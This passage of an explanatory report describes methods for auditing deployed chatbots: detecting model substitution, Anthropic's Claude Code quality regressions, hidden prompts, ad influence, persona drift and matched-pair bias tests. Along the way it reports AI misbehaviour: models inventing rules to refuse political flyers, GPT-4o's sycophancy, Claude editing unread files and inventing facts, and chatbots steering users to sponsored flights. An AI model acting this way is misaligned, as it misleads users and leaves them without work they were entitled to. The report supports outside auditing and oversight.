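When the two tokens are tied, *d* is 0 and *p* is 50%. Suppose a slight change to the model widens the gap to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises only to 51%, and the tester would need thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, *p* rises to 99%. An ordinary prompt, where the gap might start at 1, would not reveal the change at this lower temperature, because the model would pick the same token almost every time before and after it.

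Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, which makes ties more common, and small variations between runs then determine which candidate is chosen. To find prompts that produce ties, the tester sends very short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these 50 times to make a baseline. Each later check needs only five prompts, sent three times each. If an unchanged model splits its replies evenly between two answers, three replies to one prompt will all agree 25% of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

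On a wider set of altered models, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest competing method that uses only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. In a trial on real services, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one from a public notice. The provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters.

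The search found no tied prompt for about 22% of the 131 endpoints. Models that reason before replying are also awkward to monitor, because the reasoning adds cost and the service may hide the first token of that reasoning. Neither method shows whether the service got better or worse, so an alarm is only a reason to run slower tests of quality. Both methods also monitor an API, whereas many people use the model through a product.

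### Claude Code in spring 2026: the users' evidence

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. It runs on the user's computer, where it reads and edits files, and sends requests to a Claude model through Anthropic's API. Anthropic is both the deployer and the provider, but Claude Code users have better records than most chatbot users because the program saves a log of every session on their computer.

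In early 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had become careless. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on 2 April as issue 42796 on the tool's GitHub page. Laurenzo called the tool unusable for complex engineering. The complaint drew on 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

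*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same figures. Claude wrote the report using logs from benvanik, the developer who published it. Anyone with those logs could repeat the counts. The explanations need more caution, because benvanik was a frustrated customer and Claude was the product the complaint was about.

| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
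|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A programmer who edits a file without reading it is likely to break something, so these figures fit the complaints. The baseline is weak, though, because it covers only two weeks, and the number of files read per edit was already falling in that time, from 21.8 in the first few days to 5.2 in the week of 9 February. Most of the January logs were gone (benvanik says Claude deleted them). The work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to at least five to ten, across ten projects, in early March.

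Another count in the report is even weaker evidence. A script that detected Claude stopping early or making excuses fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so it may have recorded no earlier cases only because it wasn't yet running.

Until early March, the logs contained the text of Claude's reasoning. Between 5 and 12 March that text disappeared, leaving only an encrypted field called a signature. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that only Anthropic holds the key. But longer reasoning has a longer signature. In 7,146 cases where the logs contained both the text and the signature, the correlation between their lengths was 0.971, so benvanik could use the signature to estimate the length of reasoning that users could not read.

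The estimated median length of the reasoning was about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after the text had disappeared. These figures weaken the report's main claim, that the decline in quality is linked to hiding the reasoning. The estimate had fallen by two thirds before Anthropic hid any of the reasoning, and it barely changed afterwards. The later estimates also assume that Anthropic did not change how it makes signatures.

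Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing reasoning at busy hours. The report supports this by comparing the median signature length at each hour of the day. After the text disappeared, the longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before, but that figure depends on one hour with 13 samples. Without that hour and another with only 50 samples, the ratio is 2.6 again.

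### Anthropic's explanation

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the issue and copied the reply to the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. An analysis of the logs might mistake missing text for missing reasoning. The signature estimates fit his account of the display. They also show a fall in reasoning that began earlier, for which he offered two possible causes. Since 9 February, Claude Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning, and on 3 March Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" level from high to medium.

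Users could test the effort explanation themselves by raising the setting. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, set it to the maximum and still found the tool sloppy. Another user sent Cherny the identifiers of five bad sessions so that he could look them up in Anthropic's records. Posting as bcherny, he confirmed that every request in them had used high effort. The turns in which Claude had invented facts contained no reasoning, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested switching to a fixed amount of reasoning, but the user tried it and reported similar failures, so the cause remained unsettled.

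On 23 April, Anthropic published a fuller account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| A limit on the length of Claude's messages | 16 April | 20 April |

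Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. In its tests, the lower level gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which Anthropic later called the wrong tradeoff. Claude Code displayed a notice about the change, but most users kept the new default.

The bug came from an attempt to save users money. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once before continuing. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the company could no longer reuse stored work from earlier requests.

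The length limit was a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these showed that the instruction had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

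No single user could have measured a drop that small in the four days the instruction was live. If a user's tasks succeeded 80% of the time before the change and 77% after it, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 2,900 tasks from each period. The security firm TrustedSec said it had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). That figure combined defects, security issues and completion rates over the whole decline, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3% for one instruction. It is hard to interpret without the number of tasks or the normal variation.

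### How far the two accounts agree

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded from Anthropic's account that users' complaints had a real basis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* described the symptoms in Laurenzo's report as closely matching the three causes, but noted that Anthropic had not verified every claim.

The dates don't support such a close match. The logs behind the report end on 1 April, so they include only the first week of the bug and none of the period with the length limit. The number of files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest of Anthropic's three changes. This early decline remains unexplained. The new way of setting reasoning length began at about the right time, but Anthropic does not mention it in its account. Changes in benvanik's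 own work could also explain part of the fall.

Anthropic had all the records but still struggled to find the faults. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problem. Many employees used a different version of the program, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug. Once it knew what to look for, Anthropic could connect each symptom to a particular code change, remove one line at a time and measure the effect, which no user could do. It credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

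A monitor that sends its own requests to the API would have missed all three changes, because Claude Code set the effort level, added the length limit to its system prompt and sent the API the instruction to drop old reasoning. To detect such changes, a tester has to run complete tasks in the product. Even then, starting a new session each day would not have triggered the bug that dropped old reasoning. The tester would have had to return to a session after leaving it idle for over an hour.

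An API monitor could still have helped narrow down the cause. Anthropic says the API was unaffected. If an outsider had been testing the same models through the API in March and April, steady results would have supported that claim and pointed to the product layer. Anthropic also says it never deliberately degrades its models, but no outside test can settle that, because it concerns Anthropic's intentions.

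### Two faults outside the product layer

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a different kind of failure, in the servers that run the company's models. On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Late in August, a configuration error began inserting Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies, and a compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

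A monitor could in principle catch faults like these, since they can affect any request to the API, but if 0.8% of requests go wrong, it needs 373 requests for a 95% chance of encountering one, which takes almost 16 days at one request an hour. After a request reached a wrong server, later ones in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some customers had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Some faults, such as Thai characters in an English reply, are much easier to recognise than others, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

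Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. On 9 September, a notice on the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), gave dates for two of the faults, one of which had begun five weeks earlier. In an earlier notice, Anthropic had admitted to 56.5 hours of poor quality in Opus 4.1. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the admission notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

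On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a deliberate update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The model's name had stayed the same, as it had through the five major updates that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received since its launch, according to Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. ChatGPT used its own version of the model, so monitoring GPT-4o through the API might not have detected the change.

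Users noticed the flattery without any statistics. OpenAI also had evidence of it before the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in a trial comparing it with the previous version liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which was a poor way to detect this fault because people tend to like flattery.

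### What to log before anything goes wrong

An analysis like benvanik's is possible only if the user already has records from before the decline. For a tool like Claude Code, the useful ones are:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the tool behave differently? | Every message and action, in order and with times |
| Did the results get worse? | Test results, corrections and abandoned tasks |
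| Did the reasoning get shorter? | The reasoning text, or its encrypted field and any token counts |
| Did the software change? | Version number, settings and a copy of the program for each period |
| Did the user's own work change? | Projects, types of task and number of simultaneous sessions |
| Can the provider find the case? | Session or feedback identifiers |

A user who notices a decline can use the version number to find the relevant release notes. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Code's changes by version and date. Old copies of the program can be more informative, because users found Claude Code's system prompt in the files on their own computers. They could compare two versions to look for a new instruction, such as the length limit. The same check could test a Reddit user's claim, reported by InfoQ, that the length instructions remained after Anthropic said it had removed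 them.

Default logs may leave out important details. InfoQ also reported complaints that Claude Code was handing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users could see this only after turning on more detailed logging. And benvanik asked Anthropic to report how many reasoning tokens each request used, even if the text stayed hidden. That number would have let users measure the length of the reasoning directly.

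The airline's passenger has none of this, but she can ask the assistant the same few questions several times, each time in a new conversation, and save dated copies of the answers. If the answers later change, she can show that they did, but not whether the airline or the provider was responsible.

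## Finding hidden instructions and testing whether user settings override them

Suppose the airline's assistant always steers the passenger towards a voucher when she asks for a refund. The airline may have instructed it to, or the model may have learned to do so in training. The software may have fetched an old page of fare rules, or the provider may have routed her question to a cheaper model. A chatbot's default tone also affects how she takes the answer, and in some products advertising rules determine what appears beside it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) traces a chatbot's character to a series of choices by its developers, from training data to system prompts to what the screen displays. Most products offer one default character, a friendly and helpful assistant.

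*Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) argues that audits overlook a chatbot's "middle layers", such as memory, system prompts, retrieved documents and filters. An audit of a model tests it without the product around it, while an audit of a finished application examines only the replies.

Their example is an imaginary mental health chatbot. A user writes that he feels overwhelmed. The memory software adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, so the chatbot, following its therapy guidelines, treats this as a workplace problem. A safety filter then combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. An audit of the model would find that it recognises distress, and an audit of the application would record the final advice, but neither would show that the memory software had helped turn a passing complaint into an urgent case. Testing each layer separately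 would also miss this, because each worked as designed.

Neumann and Singh do not measure how often this happens, but the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were all in such layers. Testing the layers together also takes many requests. If an airline has five layers that it can switch on or off, there are 32 combinations. Sending each one the 299 questions needed to catch a fault that appears in 1% of replies would take 9,568 requests.

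### Three ways to learn the instructions

Some providers publish their system prompts. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps in dated release notes since August 2024. The notes do not cover products that other companies build on Claude, and they have left out some text that the apps add, such as tool descriptions.

xAI started publishing the prompts of its chatbot, Grok, after a scandal. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. It told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. xAI then announced that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company put the prompts in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can compare successive versions, and promised round-the-clock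 monitoring.

A repository like this might not have exposed the change, because the public copy is separate from the prompt on xAI's servers and an employee could have altered the live prompt without updating the public one. A published prompt shows only what the company claims to use, though outsiders can hold the company to that claim.

A user can partly check whether an app uses its published prompt. She picks an unusual instruction from the prompt and asks the app questions whose answers it should change. She then sends the same questions to the model through the API, with and without the instruction. If the app's replies resemble only those with the instruction, its prompt probably contains that instruction or something similar. The app could still have other, unpublished instructions. Comparing it with an API model running the whole published prompt would not show whether it does, because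 apps also add dates, tools and memory, and even trivial additions caused false alarms in the AgentProv experiments.

Another way to find hidden instructions is to ask the chatbot. Grok's account of its instructions turned out to be roughly right, but chatbots also invent rules. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gives an example in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Models refused to write a protest flyer on the grounds that they never criticised political leaders, then wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles III.

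A user can test a chatbot's account of its instructions by asking for them in several new conversations, with different wording each time. Invented text tends to vary, so long passages that recur word for word are probably real. They may still be incomplete, or come from an old prompt in the model's training data. The airline can check how reliable this method is for its own assistant by comparing the answers with the prompt it wrote.

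The remaining way to find hidden instructions is to infer them from the assistant's behaviour. The airline can delete one line of its prompt at a time and see what changes, as Anthropic did when it traced a drop in Claude Code's performance to a single prompt line. The passenger can only vary her questions. If the assistant mentions vouchers whenever she writes "refund" but never when she writes "compensation", she has good evidence of a pattern, though it could come from the prompt, the model's training or a filter.

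### How ChatGPT chooses a model

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The next month, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their emotional messages. OpenAI confirmed that it was testing a system that switched models for individual messages in sensitive conversations, and promised that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from users on its free and cheapest plans to a reasoning model, and let them choose that model themselves.

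The promise to name the model is hard to check. A chatbot can name the active model reliably only if the software supplies the name, so users still have to trust OpenAI. The substitution tests described earlier mostly run through an API, but ChatGPT's router is in the app.

A user can still test whether emotional wording changes how ChatGPT handles a message. She writes pairs of messages that ask for the same thing, one neutral and one distressed, sends each in a new conversation, and records the model label, the delay and the length of the reply. A consistent difference in delay would show that the wording has an effect, but not whether another model answered or the same model reasoned for longer.

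### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. By August, OpenAI had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It later expanded them to 31 European countries, according to Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*.

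OpenAI promises that ads never influence answers, that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate from answers, and that advertisers cannot see conversations. For the test period, it also promised not to show ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics, or to users it knew or predicted to be under 18.

Outsiders can check where the ads appear. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. That seems to conflict with the promise about health, but "healthcare" is a marketing company's category and may include harmless shopping questions. OpenAI also said it would expand advertising after the test. Still, one of the two biggest advertisers Evertune found in its pharmaceutical category was promoting comparisons of weight-loss drugs, which are clearly health products.

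The promise that ads don't influence answers is harder to test. SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of ad placements, the advertiser was not among the answer's cited sources. This suggests that buying an ad does not usually lead to a citation, but an answer can favour a product without citing its seller.

If the model receives the text of an ad, labelling the ad may not be enough to stop it from influencing replies. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. When a clearly labelled drug ad came before the case, the share of replies choosing that drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. The French medical blog post *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) adds that the effect was above 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. Only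 29.9% of replies mentioned the ad. The replies still followed medical guidelines, so a doctor reading one would have seen nothing wrong. However, the researchers put the ad directly into the model's input, and OpenAI's promise implies that ChatGPT's ads have no such effect.

A deployer can also tell the model to favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, found that Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored flight costing almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases. An airline or travel agent could easily set up a chatbot to do the same. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the experiment, a user can defeat such recommendations in 12 models with a short request for a table. This is easy to do, but the user has to suspect the bias first. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites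 a finding that 49% of users can't detect ads woven into a reply.

ChatGPT's settings allow a direct test of OpenAI's promise, because Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. A tester could open new accounts on the Free plan, leave ads on in half of them, and ask all of them the same shopping questions. If ads have no influence, the advertised brand should appear in the answers equally often in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the drug study, the tester would need about 240 replies from each group. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more. Comparing a Free account with one on the ad-free Plus plan would be easier, but a difference might come from the plans' models rather than the ads.

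The people who test chatbots may not see the ads that other users see. A researcher on ChatGPT's Plus or Pro plan, for example, would see none. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study published on 5 August 2026, which found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads in ChatGPT.

### How long a tone setting lasts

A user who finds a chatbot too warm can ask it to be more detached. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how long chatbots follow such requests. They had a model write 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. They then ran every script on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions: no added persona, a sarcastic persona, and a cold persona meant to be formal and emotionless. The user's messages were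 the same each time, so only the persona or chance could make the replies differ.

This produced 90,000 replies. A model acting as judge scored each from 1 to 7 for harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness, empathic language and human-likeness. For each message, the researchers then calculated how far the persona's score was from the default score:

*D* = |*Y*(persona) − *Y*(default)|

If the default reply scores 5 for empathy and the cold reply scores 2, *D* is 3. The researchers averaged *D* over the first three measures for the sarcastic persona and over the last two for the cold one. A falling average means the chatbot is drifting back to its default style.

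| Model | Sarcastic: early turns | Sarcastic: late turns | Cold: early turns | Cold: late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |

DeepSeek and GPT lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept almost all of its own. The cold persona weakened in all three models, most of all in conversations about mental health. Reani and colleagues call this "affective default lock-in". That is a strong term for the result, since the cold persona kept 72% to 85% of its early distance from the default.

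The scoring has weaknesses too. The judge's scores correlated closely with human ratings on empathy (0.97) but much less on human-likeness (0.54). For each reply, the judge also received three human-rated examples from the same persona and part of the conversation. Early and late replies were therefore scored against different examples, which could have created some of the apparent drift or hidden some real drift.

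The researchers set the personas in the system prompt, which has more authority than a user's settings. They treat their results as an upper limit on user control, so an ordinary custom instruction might fade sooner. The three models are also old. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and still found that many drifted.

A chatbot may drift back to its default for reasons other than the provider overriding the user. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instruction has less influence as the conversation grows. In the coding sessions, the models drifted away from their usual assistant style, which supports this explanation and suggests that long conversations can weaken the provider's chosen character as well as the user's.

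### Testing a custom instruction

A reader can run a smaller version of this experiment on any chatbot that accepts custom instructions:

1. Turn memory off and set an instruction that is easy to check, such as "Never express sympathy, never praise my question and never end with an offer of help."
2. Write 30 messages that each make sense alone and would normally prompt such remarks, such as worries about money or health.
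3. Send all 30 in one conversation without reacting to the replies. Do this in five new conversations, shuffling the messages each time so that the saddest ones don't always come last.
4. Run two more conversations with the instruction off, spread among the others. If those replies rarely contain sympathy, praise or offers of help, the messages need rewriting.
5. Ask someone else to mark which replies break the instruction, without telling them where in the conversation each reply came.
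6. In each conversation, compare the number of violations in the first ten replies with the number in the last ten.

If the instruction does not fade, the chance that the last ten replies contain more violations is at most one half in each conversation. The chance of this happening in all five conversations is then at most 1 in 32, or about 3%, so that result would be good evidence of drift.

The timing of the violations can help to explain them. If the chatbot ignores the user's instruction from the first reply, a higher-ranking instruction may be blocking it, or the setting may never have reached the model. If the chatbot obeys at first and then drifts, the tester can run further conversations and repeat the instruction after message 20. If the later replies improve, the original instruction had probably lost influence as the conversation went on, because a higher-ranking instruction would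 have blocked the reminder too.

### Political criticism and government pressure

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models from six companies with requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent each request five times and collected 13,524 replies.

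When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal. The difference varied greatly between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
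| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Local law doesn't explain the whole pattern. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of such requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject from text about its dispute with China, but the study can't show this. The report also appears to contain a mistake, because its refusal rates for Taiwan don't match its main text for several models. They would match if the labels of the two Google models were swapped with those of the two DeepSeek models, and the labels of the two OpenAI models were swapped with each other. The Claude figures match the main text.

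A user who gets a refusal cannot tell what caused it. The model may have learned a country's restrictions from its training text, or safety training may have taught it that protests are dangerous. The company may have written a rule, or a government may have asked for one. Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it couldn't help, which fits any of these causes. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The law is real, but the citation is not evidence that Thailand contacted Google or that Google wrote a rule about it.

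Published weights can help testers narrow down the cause of a refusal. If Llama 4 Maverick still refuses when a tester runs it on their own computer, the cause must be in the model and not in a filter on a company's servers. But the weights don't show why Meta trained the model as it did. Even Meta's own records might not show whether a rule came from company policy or government pressure, because a company can write a rule to avoid trouble with a government that never asked for the rule.

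Some government pressure on companies is public. Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. If a company then changed its model's answers, users would not know whether it had corrected a bias or given in to the government.

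The study also has the gap Neumann and Singh describe, because the researchers used APIs, wrote their own short system prompt and turned off the cloud companies' extra filters. The results therefore apply to the models and not to the apps most people use. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy has shaped a reply. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), several AI companies did not immediately respond to questions about the study.

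### The case for private and fixed instructions

Providers have reasons to keep some instructions private. Someone who knows exactly what a filter detects can word a request to get past it. A good system prompt also takes work to write, and a competitor could copy it in seconds.

There is also a good case for rules that users can't change. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues gave each model a persona with instructions to be unethical and psychologically harmful to a user who had written about mental health. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona in all 100 trials, and DeepSeek's service blocked all 100. Gemini adopted it every time. A fixed rule would have protected that user, and parental controls would be useless if a child could switch them off by asking. Routing can be defended on similar grounds, since a person in distress may need a more careful model than the one they selected.

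These arguments are much weaker for tone. Reani and colleagues accept that providers should block harmful personas, but they see no comparable reason to make it hard for users to keep a neutral style. A company can also keep a rule's exact wording private while telling users that the rule exists and who asked for it. In 2024, following a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta began doing something similar on its social networks, telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request.

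## Testing how the chatbot treats different people

A passenger who gets a vague answer about her refund may wonder whether the airline's assistant would have told someone else more. She can't tell from her own conversations, which contain only the replies she received. To find out, a tester has to present the assistant with two passengers who differ in only one way.

### One difference at a time

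Suppose a consumer group suspects that the assistant serves older passengers badly. Its tester writes realistic refund questions in *matched pairs*, which are identical except that the passenger is 34 in one version and 74 in the other. Before sending anything, the tester writes down what counts as a failure, such as any reply that omits the right to a cash refund. The tester then sends each message in a new conversation, in random order so that an update halfway through affects both ages alike. Someone who doesn't know which age goes with which reply scores the replies, and the tester compares the failure rates for the two ages.

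Testers have to set the scoring rule before the test because replies can differ in many ways, including length, warmth and accuracy. Checking 20 unrelated measures or attributes raises the risk of a false alarm just as running a test 20 times does, so a test should begin with one measure and one attribute.

Testers can easily change more than one thing about a user by accident. A first name, for example, can suggest sex, ethnicity and class at the same time. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, submitted homework to ChatGPT's tutoring mode from two teenage accounts. A pop-up with an option to show the answer appeared in 43% of responses for the 13-year-old and 90% for the 17-year-old. But the younger account was also linked to a parent's, and a parental schedule had turned on its tutoring mode, while the older account used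 a typed command. The gap may therefore have nothing to do with age.

A tester also has to decide whether to give the attribute in the account details or in the messages. The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never moved the accounts to its version for teenagers. Writing "I am 13" in a message therefore tests how the model answers a child, but not the protections that come with a teenage account.

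### How many tries a comparison takes

Comparing two groups takes more tries than finding a single fault, because chance affects both failure rates. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the failure rates that the tester wants to tell apart, and *p̄* their average. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of tries in each group is

*n* = [1.960 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

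The 1.960 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the power. If the assistant fails 10% of younger passengers and 15% of older ones, the top of the fraction is about 1.714 and the bottom is 0.0025, so the tester needs 686 tries per group, or 1,372 in all. Small differences quickly become expensive:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Tries per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
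| 10% and 11% | about 14,750 |

Matching can reduce the number of questions needed if the assistant tends to fail on the same questions for both ages. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, eight fail for both passengers, seven only for the older one and two only for the younger one. The failure rates are still 15% and 10%, but about 280 pairs would be enough because the eight shared failures no longer add noise to the comparison. The questions should also vary, because sending one question 686 times gives a precise result only for that question.

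The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from finding no difference. The Youth AI Safety Institute put 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects to accounts registered to users aged 13 and 17, and noticed no meaningful difference in the replies. If the replies were independent, a test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it were at least as large as 10% versus 21%. Equal treatment may itself be the fault here, since many parents would want a chatbot to answer a 13-year-old differently from a 17-year-old.

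### When the chatbot remembers

Memory breaks the method in two ways. If the tester leaves it on, a chatbot that has read "I am 74" in one conversation may use that in the next, where the passenger is supposed to be 34. Each version then needs its own account, and replies from one account share a history, so they are no longer independent. Suppose the tester collects ten replies from each of 70 accounts per group, and replies within an account have a correlation of 0.2. The 700 replies are then worth only

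700 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 250

independent ones, far short of the 686 that the comparison needs.

Turning memory off solves that problem but makes the test less realistic, because a long-standing user may receive replies shaped by years of past chats. A tester can't recreate that history, and long-standing users have no way to see the replies other people receive.

That user can at least run a test inside her own account. She writes 20 questions and asks each one once with memory on and once with it off, tossing a coin to decide which comes first. She then gives the unlabelled pairs of replies to a friend, who picks the better reply in each pair. If memory makes no difference to quality, the friend is equally likely to pick either reply, and would prefer the memory-off reply in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. That result would be good evidence that the chatbot serves this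 user worse because of what it has stored about her, but it would not show whether the same happens to other people.

### Users who compare notes

Users of other systems have found unfair treatment by pooling what they saw. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. In their best-known case, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped out the colleague. Other users posted their own test pictures, built on each other's results and shared counter-evidence. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but had missed the problem.

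Shen and colleagues divide an audit by users into four stages: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, users form and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes it. They argue that users catch problems professional auditors miss because users have experience the auditors lack. At one company, a team spent months removing biases from image-captioning software and learned only after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

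Everyday audits by users are harder to do on chatbots than on Twitter's image cropping. Twitter users could look at the same cropped picture, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different replies, either by chance or because their chat histories differ. People also post the replies that shock them and not the ordinary ones, so their screenshots don't show how often the chatbot fails. Everyday audits of chatbots are therefore most useful for deciding what to test.

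Tools can make users' tests more rigorous. Shen and colleagues mention ImageNet Roulette, a website by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen that let anyone test an image-labelling model on pictures of their choice. A similar tool for chatbots could take a user's question, write the matched version, send both in random order and hide which reply was which. It would have to work inside the user's account, because an API request would not include what the chatbot remembers about her.

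Users can also donate their chat logs to researchers. Researchers studying web search have similarly collected people's real Google results through a browser extension to look for partisan bias. Donated logs contain what the chatbot actually told long-standing users, which researchers can't learn from clean accounts. But donors choose to take part, and they may remove embarrassing chats. They also ask different questions, so if older donors get worse answers, it may be because they asked harder questions.

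Asking every donor to send the same question from their own account would remove that last problem. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 15% would then take 686 donors in each age group, with one reply each. But 74-year-olds and 34-year-olds have different chat histories, so the result could show that older users receive worse answers, but not that their age is the reason.

### Pooling counts without sharing chats

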